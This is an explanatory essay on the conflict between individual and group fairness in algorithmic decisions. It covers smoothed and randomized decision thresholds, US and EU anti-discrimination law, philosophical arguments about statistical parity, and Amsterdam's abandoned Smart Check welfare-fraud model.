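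Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also compared the best available trade-offs among the many models they had trained. On Adult, improving independence by 33% lowered accuracy by 4% and consistency by 1%. The loss of consistency is small, but it shows that the two goals can conflict on real data. On German Credit, by contrast, a 2% loss of accuracy allowed a 33% improvement in both independence and consistency.

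The group graph did worst on group fairness in 100 simulated data sets, although the paper proves that it leads to independence. The proof applies only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, and it shows only that the groups' average scores become equal. The experiments stopped after ten rounds and then applied a threshold, which two groups can pass at different rates even if their average scores match. The graph also tended to become unstable, because each representative is linked to everyone in its group.

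### Replacing hard thresholds

An organisation that can't retrain its model, or that buys scores from another company, can still change how it turns scores into decisions. One method, *reject-option classification*, changes decisions only in uncertain cases. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the designer picks a confidence level, such as 60%. When the model's confidence is below that level, members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable decision and members of the other group don't. Two people from different groups with the same score near the boundary may therefore get opposite decisions.

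A hard threshold violates individual fairness even within a group, because the chance of approval jumps from 0 to 1 between two almost identical scores. No constant K is large enough to allow for that jump, however smooth the original score was.

Lotteries don't necessarily make a rule fair to individuals. A method by Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) equalises error rates by giving each group two thresholds. It refuses everyone below the lower one, approves everyone above the upper one and gives everyone in between the same chance of approval. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to American credit scores from 2003. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance of a loan, while one with a score of 25 has a 50% chance, though the first is only 1.03 times as likely to default. The applicant who scored 25 also has the same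 chance as one who scored 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default.

Small and colleagues replace the fixed chance with a curve that rises continuously from 0 at the lower threshold t₀ to 1 at the upper threshold t₁. If the fixed chance was p, the curve reaches p at the score

τ = t₀ + (1 − p) × (t₁ − t₀).

Suppose the thresholds are 25 and 50 and p is 0.8, so τ is 30. In the simplest version, an applicant's chance rises linearly from 0 to 80% between scores of 25 and 30, then linearly to 100% at 50. The average chance over the interval is still 80%. Real applicants aren't evenly spread across it, so the designer has to search for thresholds and values of p that equalise the error rates.

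On the credit data, the most accurate single threshold for each group left a gap of 0.28 in error rates. Both the fixed lotteries and the curves reduced it to less than 0.0002. The curves also treated applicants more smoothly, and they changed accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points in each of the three groups that received them.

The rule was smoother for some groups than for others. This table shows the most that one more point of credit score could change an applicant's chance of getting a loan.

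| Group | Fixed lottery | Straight lines | Smoothest curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | sudden jump | 4.4 percentage points | 2.7 percentage points |
| Asian | sudden jump | 14.8 percentage points | 6.4 percentage points |
| Black | sudden jump | 22.2 percentage points | 9.2 percentage points |
| Hispanic | hard threshold at 30 | hard threshold at 30 | hard threshold at 30 |

Hispanic applicants got no curve. The method brings every group's error rates to the level of the group for which the score predicts worst, and that group keeps a single hard threshold. In a second test, on COMPAS scores, African-American men kept the hard threshold.

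Small and colleagues also propose a new criterion, *equalised individual odds*, which requires that any chance available to someone in one group be available to someone in every other group. The fixed lotteries fail it because some white applicants have a 50% chance that no black applicant has, and some black applicants have a 97.2% chance that no white applicant has. But the new rule also fails it if we include Hispanic applicants, whose chance is always 0 or 1.

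The method aims for separation rather than independence. Small and colleagues assume that two people with different protected attributes are too different to count as similar, so the method compares people only with members of their own group. Like fair affirmative action, it avoids the conflict between groups by leaving out comparisons across them.

### Drawing the threshold at random

A lender can also smooth a threshold by choosing it at random. If the threshold falls between 60 and 70, with every value equally likely, someone who scores 63 has a 30% chance of passing and someone who scores 64 has a 40% chance. The wider the range, the less each point changes the chance of passing.

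*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) applies this method to applicants who can improve their scores with effort, for example by joining activities that a college rewards. With a fixed threshold, an applicant just close enough to reach it makes the effort, while a slightly weaker one gives up. Two similar people can then differ sharply in both their results and their effort. Zuo and Khalili prove that a random threshold prevents both sharp differences if it is not too likely to fall within any one small range. Their calculation lets applicants respond to the threshold that the lender actually draws, so the lender would have to announce it in advance.

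Linear programming finds the most accurate distribution of thresholds. To add independence, the designer gives each group its own distribution and limits the gap between the groups' approval rates. Zuo and Khalili tested this on 5,000 simulated applicants with realistic credit scores and on the records of 18,692 law students, to predict who would pass the bar exam. The F1 score measures accuracy from 0 to 1. The ratio in the table is the largest difference in treatment between two people divided by the distance between them, so a lower ratio is fairer.

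| Data and rule | F1 score | Largest ratio | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, fixed threshold | 0.986 | 4.42 | 0.355 |
| Credit, random threshold | 0.986 | 1.00 | 0.356 |
| Credit, random thresholds with limited gap | 0.756 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| Law school, fixed threshold | 0.680 | 3.16 | 0.443 |
| Law school, random threshold | 0.587 | 0.56 | 0.476 |
| Law school, random thresholds with limited gap | 0.575 | 0.69 | 0.026 |

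On the credit data, the random threshold improved individual fairness without reducing accuracy, but it left the gap between black and white applicants unchanged. Closing most of that gap reduced accuracy substantially. Among the law students, the random threshold widened the gap slightly, from 0.443 to 0.476. Limiting the gap then reduced it to 0.026 but raised the largest ratio from 0.56 to 0.69. This made individual fairness worse, though it was still much better than under a fixed threshold.

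The ratio of exactly 1.00 in the credit data doesn't mean that black and white applicants with the same score had the same chance. Zuo and Khalili include race among the features that determine distance. If the data record race as 0 or 1, two such applicants are 1 apart, and since their chances can't differ by more than 1, their ratio can't exceed 1. The ratio can therefore barely detect the unfairness that group-specific thresholds are most likely to cause. A designer who wants to detect this unfairness should recalculate the ratio without race.

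### What the tests cover

Benítez-Peña and colleagues searched for research that deals explicitly with both kinds of fairness and selected 16 works, from Dwork and colleagues' paper to studies published in 2025. Nine of them intervene during training, all using some form of penalty or constraint.

In the review's table, Adult and German Credit each appear in nine of the 16 works and COMPAS in eight. (The text gives a figure of about 20% of the studies for each, which looks like its share of all uses of data sets.) A method that does well on these three may succeed because of their quirks. The nearest-neighbour graph's opposite results on German Credit and Adult suggest this. The review found few tests on images or text.

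The works also use different measures. One reports the average difference between neighbours, another the steepest change in a curve and another the largest ratio for any pair, so readers can't rank the methods by comparing published figures. Only one of the 16 systematically analyses fairness, accuracy and the computation required together. Most methods require everyone's protected attributes during training, which organisations often don't have. According to the review, 56% of the works have public code, but that figure leaves out the code that Small and colleagues released.

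A designer would therefore do better to test several methods on the organisation's own data than to pick the one with the best published result. The test should include a rule that ignores fairness and one that treats everyone alike, because some apparently fair models hardly improve on the latter. It should also compare people with similar qualifications from different groups, which several of these experiments did not do.

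### Legal limits on group-specific adjustment

Many of these methods treat people with the same score differently because they belong to different groups. This is illegal in some settings, and the next section discusses whether it is ever morally right.

In the 1980s the US Employment Service ranked people who took its aptitude test within their racial group and sent employers the percentiles. Congress ended the practice with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The least-change rule begins with the same within-group ranking. An employer that used rank matching, group-specific thresholds or a separate curve for each group would risk violating the ban, at least if a court regarded the model's score as the result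 of a test.

Wu and colleagues associate group fairness with disparate impact, and individual unfairness with *disparate treatment*, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. An employer's obligations under the two doctrines can conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, and that fear of a disparate-impact lawsuit justified it only if the city had strong evidence that it would lose. The Court still allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

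This distinction favours methods that change the rule before anyone applies. For example, an employer can drop a requirement the job doesn't need, or merge score bands for everyone. Penalties that use race or sex during training but not for decisions are harder to classify, because the employer doesn't adjust any applicant's score but does choose the scoring formula partly for its effect on groups.

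Similar limits apply outside employment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, which makes separate loan thresholds for different groups hard to defend. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so an American university would take a legal risk if it added points to Ben's score because he is black.

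Federal pressure to reduce group gaps has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and employees can still sue under Title VII, which contains both the disparate-impact standard for employers and the ban on adjusting test scores. So an employer still can't ignore a large gap or close it by adjusting scores.

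European Union law prohibits direct discrimination and neutral practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification, but it allows some positive action. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a preference for equally qualified women where they were underrepresented, provided that the employer considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave posts to less qualified candidates of the underrepresented sex. A tie-break with individual review is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than an automatic adjustment that moves weaker candidates ahead of stronger ones.

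The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with a different obstacle, the lack of data about protected attributes. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and the providers follow specified safeguards. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The discrimination directives still restrict the use of ethnic origin to decide individual cases, even where the Act allows providers to use it to correct a model.

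## Choosing which requirement gives way

The law prohibits some adjustments, but it rarely settles whether a designer should put equal results for groups ahead of similar treatment for individuals. Most philosophers and computer scientists who have tried to answer this question start by asking why the groups differ in the data.

### Whether to believe the measurements

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes three spaces in college admissions. The *construct space* contains the qualities that ought to determine who is admitted, such as an applicant's grit. The *observed space* contains what the college can measure, such as answers to a survey about grit. The *decision space* contains the results. People with similar grit should get similar results, but the college sees only the survey, so it has to make an assumption about how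 the survey relates to grit.

One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the distances between people in the data are close to the true distances. If so, a rule that treats people with similar data similarly also treats truly similar people similarly, and forcing equal results on the groups is unfair. Another assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of true qualities, so any large gap between them in the data comes from biased measurement. In that case, equalising the groups' results removes an unjustified gap, while treating people with similar data similarly carries the bias into the results.

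"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups differ but the college should ignore the difference because it comes from things like the quality of local schools. Friedler and colleagues treat both readings alike because the mathematics is the same. They conclude that choosing a fairness measure requires taking a view about the world, and that designers should state theirs.

Real cases often lie between the two assumptions. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the groups averaged 60 and 70, the test understates everyone's ability in the first group by b points and is accurate for the second. Raw scores then put a member of the first group b points below an equally able member of the second. If the college closes the whole 10-point gap to satisfy independence, the member of the first group is instead 10 − b points ahead. The difference is 3 points under raw scores and 7 under independence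 when b = 3, and 8 and 2 when b = 8. Independence therefore treats equally able people more alike only if biased measurement explains more than half of the gap. The best correction is b points, which gives equally able people the same score.

Nobody can observe b directly, but there may be evidence about it. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African American students.

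The outcome data can be biased too. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a group whose members are more likely than others to be arrested for the same crime. Suppose 40 of every 100 people released from prison reoffend in each of two groups, but police rearrest 30 of those 40 in one group and 20 in the other. A tool trained on arrest records will learn base rates of 30% and 20%. If its scores match those records, it will also pass a sufficiency test, because the auditor checks them against the same records.

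### Whether the conflict is only apparent

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues that the two kinds of fairness don't rest on opposing principles. The consistency that individual fairness seems to express requires a view about which features make people alike, and the egalitarian principles that group fairness seems to express can supply one. Luck egalitarians, for example, object to inequalities that come from bad luck rather than choice. They could ask a college to discount the advantage from expensive test preparation when it measures how similar two applicants are.

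On this view, each assumption about the cause of a gap has a matching measure in both families.

| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric based on raw scores | Equal calibration, a form of sufficiency |
| Unjust conditions | Metric with a group-specific adjustment | Independence |

Suppose a college decides that hardship lowers one group's SAT scores by 100 points on average. It then treats an applicant from that group with 1500 points as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. If it admits the first and rejects the second, the rejected applicant may call the decision unfair, but the dispute is really about the 100-point adjustment. Binns accepts that this dispute remains. It is a conflict between views of society, and the same kind of conflict can arise over which of two group measures to use, as it did with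 COMPAS.

Binns argues that even an individually fair model doesn't judge people on their own circumstances, because it gives the same answer to everyone with the same features. He is replying to people who might defend individual fairness because they think everyone deserves to be judged that way. Anyone who objects to all generalising of this kind has a reason not to use a model at all.

Even when everyone agrees about the causes, probably more of the conflict remains than Binns suggests. If the groups' average SAT scores differ by 150 points and everyone agrees that hardship explains 100 of them, the adjusted metric still leaves a gap of 50. Enforcing independence would close that gap too, so people who are alike under the agreed metric would get different results. The pairs in the table match neatly only when the whole gap has one cause. Binns thinks the simplest workable assumption is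 sometimes that disadvantage explains the whole gap, but a college that adopts this assumption for convenience should say so.

Even where a gap has a single cause, the two measures in the same row don't detect the same faults. Suppose that in each of two districts, half of a lender's applicants have an 80% chance of repaying and half have a 20% chance. The lender scores people individually in one district and gives everybody in the other a score of 0.5. If both groups have the same mix of applicants in each district, the scores are calibrated for each group and also satisfy independence. Yet two people who each have an 80% chance of repaying get scores of 0.8 and 0.5 because they live in different districts. Agreeing about the causes settles who counts as similar, but a group test still can't compare those people with each other.

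### The case against independence

The objections to independence come mainly from two papers. Dwork and colleagues showed that it permits careless, malicious or targeted selection within a group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) also objected to careless selection, which the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls "laziness". They added that independence rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups.

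Räz finds this case weak and points out that separation and sufficiency are vulnerable to subset targeting too. Friedler and colleagues respond to the self-fulfilling prophecy by noting that an employer might interview unqualified minority candidates to make the interview figures look equal and then hire none of them, but a test of the hiring decisions would detect this. Their reply doesn't help if the employer hires the weak candidates and later cites their poor results, so independence still needs separation or a similar test alongside it.

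The objection about perfect predictors depends on the recorded outcomes being worth predicting. In the arrest example, a perfect predictor of rearrest would label 30% of one group and 20% of the other as high-risk, even though both groups reoffend equally often. The objection is much stronger when the recorded outcomes are accurate and the decision is supposed to follow them.

Räz also argues that independence plays a distinctive role in fairness. One reason to think so is that it doesn't use outcome data, so it can reveal a gap that biased records would hide. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends it where those records are unreliable. Dwork and colleagues concede that it "neutralizes redundant encodings", which are features that reveal a person's group even though the model never sees the group directly. Under independence, a lender that uses postcodes as a stand-in for race must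 still approve each racial group at the same rate. Independence also measures representation, which error rates don't. Bargh and colleagues show that it holds exactly when each group's share of the people selected equals its share of the population, and they mention its use in a study of minority overrepresentation in the Dutch criminal justice system.

But a good way to measure a gap isn't always a good target. An agency can calculate how often it selects each group, investigate a difference and find a good reason for it. If it is required to equalize the rates, its staff can do so by selecting people carelessly, and according to the survey, this kind of masking is particularly easy under independence. These arguments support checking independence almost everywhere and enforcing it only where there is a further reason.

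### Why past injustice does not settle the matter

Injustice would be another obvious reason to require statistical parity. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) examine whether it is a sufficient reason. They first split "we're all equal" into two claims, that groups have equal potential at birth and that they have equal abilities now. *Life's bias* is whatever makes people with the same potential develop different abilities, such as schools, money and family connections. *Measurement bias* distorts the record of those abilities.

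In an example from Binns, women have worse repayment records than men. If bank clerks let men pay late, the records are wrong. If women are more often single parents with unpredictable expenses, the records may be right because repaying really is harder for them. Correcting for the clerks' leniency makes a lender's predictions more accurate, but correcting for the burdens of single parenthood makes them less accurate, and somebody has to cover the losses from the extra defaults.

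Life's bias isn't always unjust. Parents in one culture may read more bedtime stories to their children than parents in another, and some philosophers see nothing unjust in the resulting advantage. So the most plausible rule is that independence is required if and only if groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has made them look unequal. Hertweck and colleagues reject this rule because of two imagined cases.

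The first concerns a severe congenital disorder. Two groups are equally prone to it, but discrimination has left many mothers in one group too poor to move away from factories whose pollution causes it. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but gives the child monthly migraines. Doctors have a perfect test and treat exactly the children who need it, so they treat more children in the poorer group. This violates independence, and the difference between the groups results from injustice. Yet nobody has any reason to want a different decision, since any change would leave a sick child untreated or give a healthy child migraines.

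A critic may object that a medical treatment is unlike a loan or a job, because healthy people don't want it. Hertweck and colleagues answer that other goods can also harm those who receive them. A student may struggle on a course that is too demanding, and a prisoner released on parole may reoffend and return with a worse record. That is true, but many people who don't get loans or jobs could have made good use of them, and real tests are sometimes wrong. The medical example refutes the general rule, but it doesn't show that injustice is irrelevant when everyone wants the same scarce thing.

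In the other case, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other in the suburbs, only because people slightly prefer to live near others like themselves. A drone is more likely to save someone in the city, so a model that maximises lives saved sends most of the drones there. Hertweck and colleagues think both groups should have the same prospects of rescue, even though no injustice caused the difference.

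Hertweck and colleagues admit that this example is less robust. To see why, suppose 50 people are stranded in each area and there are 12 flights. Each flight to the city saves five people, and each flight to the suburbs saves one. Saving as many people as possible means sending ten flights to the city and two to the suburbs, which saves 52. Equal chances require two flights to the city and ten to the suburbs, which saves 20. Few people would accept 32 more deaths for equal chances. Sending eight flights to the city and four to the suburbs would save 44 and double the suburban chance of rescue from 4% to 8%. Hertweck and colleagues favour a compromise of this kind, so the case supports giving equal chances some weight, but not making them an absolute requirement.

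### A group version of similar treatment

Eva would avoid the choice by replacing individual fairness with base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates. Part of this requirement is that the gap in scores be no larger than the gap in base rates, which is the Lipschitz condition applied to groups instead of people.

The advantage is that we can use base rates to measure how similar two groups are, whereas there is no agreed way to measure how similar two people are. If a second algorithm picks the features that make people similar, someone has to check whether that algorithm is fair, and checking it for individual fairness would require another metric. Equally accurate algorithms may also pick different features. Dwork and colleagues suggested that people might have a say in how they are compared, but Eva points out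 that a person could choose a metric that hides the bias against them.

Eva then compares the two criteria on the six abuses that Dwork and colleagues listed. Both can detect open discrimination and redlining when the groups are similar in the relevant way, but can miss them when the groups differ. The self-fulfilling prophecy is harder to detect with base rate tracking, because swapping the scores of a strong candidate and a weak one from the same group leaves the group's average unchanged. Eva concedes this, but replies that equal error rates or calibration would detect such swaps if they happened often.

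This reply works when the strong candidates would succeed and the weak ones would fail, but not when the people whose scores are swapped have the same outcome. In the earlier example, the lender that shut out one district had perfect group figures, although ten people who would have repaid had no chance of a loan. Group criteria can therefore do as well as individual fairness against many of the listed abuses, but not against arbitrary treatment of equally deserving people.

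Base rates don't remove the moral question either. In the arrest example, both groups reoffend equally often, but base rate tracking would require their average scores to differ by 10 percentage points, which would build police bias into the tool. Eva says that predictions can be fair even if the process behind the data was not, and that decision-makers can still favour a disadvantaged group when they use the predictions. That may be right, but the designer then faces the same choice when the predictions are used.

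Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, asks what a group criterion would demand if it had to hold for every possible way of dividing people into groups. Equal error rates would then require the same score for everyone with the same outcome, which is a way of treating like cases alike. This supports Eva's view that group and individual fairness share an ideal. But the only similarity this standard recognises is the true outcome, which nobody knows in advance, and Stewart notes that a score could meet the standard while ranking everyone who has the outcome below everyone who lacks it.

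### Six questions to ask in order

No position above is right for every decision, but each depends on facts or values that a designer can examine. The table lists these as questions.

| Question | Answers that favour independence | Answers that favour similar treatment | Answers that favour a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the rule distribute? | A scarce benefit that nearly everyone wants and can use | Something that helps some people and harms others | Rescue or aid, where equal chances and the total good both matter |
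| 2. Can we trust the outcome data? | No, they reflect who the authorities watched or favoured | Yes, independent checks support them | Partly, and we can estimate the bias |
| 3. Why do the groups differ? | Biased measurement or unjust conditions explain most of the gap | Choices or needs that the decision ought to respect | Several causes, none of them dominant |
| 4. Who bears each kind of error? | Selection hurts the whole group, even when it is correct | Errors mainly hurt the person concerned | Mistakes fall mostly on innocent people in one group |
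| 5. Is there a defensible metric? | No, or only one that repeats the bias in the data | Yes, and the people affected can examine it | Yes within groups, but not between them |
| 6. What may the designer lawfully adjust? | The rule itself, for everyone and in advance | Nothing that depends on a person's group | Tie-breaks or other limited preferences |

The first question comes first because its answer can make the others unnecessary. If accurate decisions serve everyone, as in the medical example, the designer should work on accuracy. The designer should also ask whether the decision ought to be based on a prediction at all.

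The second question comes before the third because the gap to be explained may not exist. An organisation can test its records by closely examining a random sample of cases, including cases it would normally ignore. For example, a tax office could audit a few hundred people at random and compare the results with its records of past audits, which cover only people its staff already suspected.

The answer to the fourth question may be that neither requirement has priority. Police stops in the street can humiliate a community even if many of them turn up something illegal, so equal stop rates matter. When a court wrongly detains someone, the harm comes from the mistake, so separation may be the more important test.

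Individuals should not be treated arbitrarily, even when there is no good metric. An auditor can still look for obvious cases, such as two applicants with identical finances and different results. The law comes last because it mostly limits methods rather than goals, but a designer should check for outright bans before spending money on a model.

When the answers disagree, doubts about the outcome data should usually count most. Error rates, calibration and any metric based on predicted outcomes depend on those data, so a designer who doesn't trust the data can rely on little besides independence and direct comparisons between people.

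### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers decided which benefit applications to investigate, and the model was meant to take over this first screening. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the model and traced its history. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents their account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the calculations.

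The city was mostly distributing a burden. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city argued that a correct flag could help an applicant, since finding an error early prevents debt, and it hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. If correct flags help and wrong ones only harm, accuracy matters a lot. Equal treatment alone would be easy to achieve. Until 2007 the department visited every applicant at home, which satisfied both independence and individual fairness but imposed the burden on everyone.

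The Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to the project itself. The city presented its plans in late 2021, and in response to the council's comments it used fewer variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, writing that the project affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, later asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such an algorithm would have used the same kind of prediction to distribute benefits.

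The outcome data were doubtful. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could have picked up the caseworkers' prejudices, and the city admitted that its label for applications worth investigating was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, so it chose a measure called the *false positive share*, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model.

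| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first row tests independence, the third tests part of separation, and the last tests part of sufficiency. The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the last measure and against non-Dutch applicants by the others.

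The city's measure, the false positive share, is a reasonable way to measure how a burden falls on whole groups, but equalizing it can leave innocent people unevenly protected. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that is not worth investigating. The figures imply that this second share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 14%, an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of being flagged and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 35% chance.

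The original model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city responded by *reweighting* the training data. Among applicants labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others, and did the reverse among applicants without that label. This made nationality and errors less closely connected in the data the model learned from. In effect, the city moved towards "we're all equal", although the published accounts don't show that it had established why the groups differed.

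In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the last measure in the table grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. De Zwart warned that the model might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes, which would be fairness gerrymandering. The city's checks compared broad groups, and it would have been useful to also compare applicants with nearly identical paperwork. Smart Check was suited to this because it used only 15 characteristics and a type of model that lets people see how each one affects the score. Nationality was not one of them, so the reweighting used it only in training and did not adjust anyone's score directly.

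The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register, a government website. Employees checked each flagged application before a full investigation began. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications worth investigating. The bias also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

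Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because errors were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would then run from about −1 to +5 percentage points. With figures like these, the city could not have shown whether the model discriminated against women. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing.

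In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that a model with "enormous bias" would have been hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says more generally that it might be better to prevent fraud than to optimise a model afterwards.

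Stopping was defensible, since the model was no longer clearly more accurate than the caseworkers and the doubts about its data remained. If the city tried again, the answers to the six questions would support monitoring how often the model flags each group, comparing similar applications directly, and investigating a small random sample to find out how common errors are. The same checks would be worth applying to the caseworkers, who are doing the screening again. In the city's own analysis, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. According to the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.
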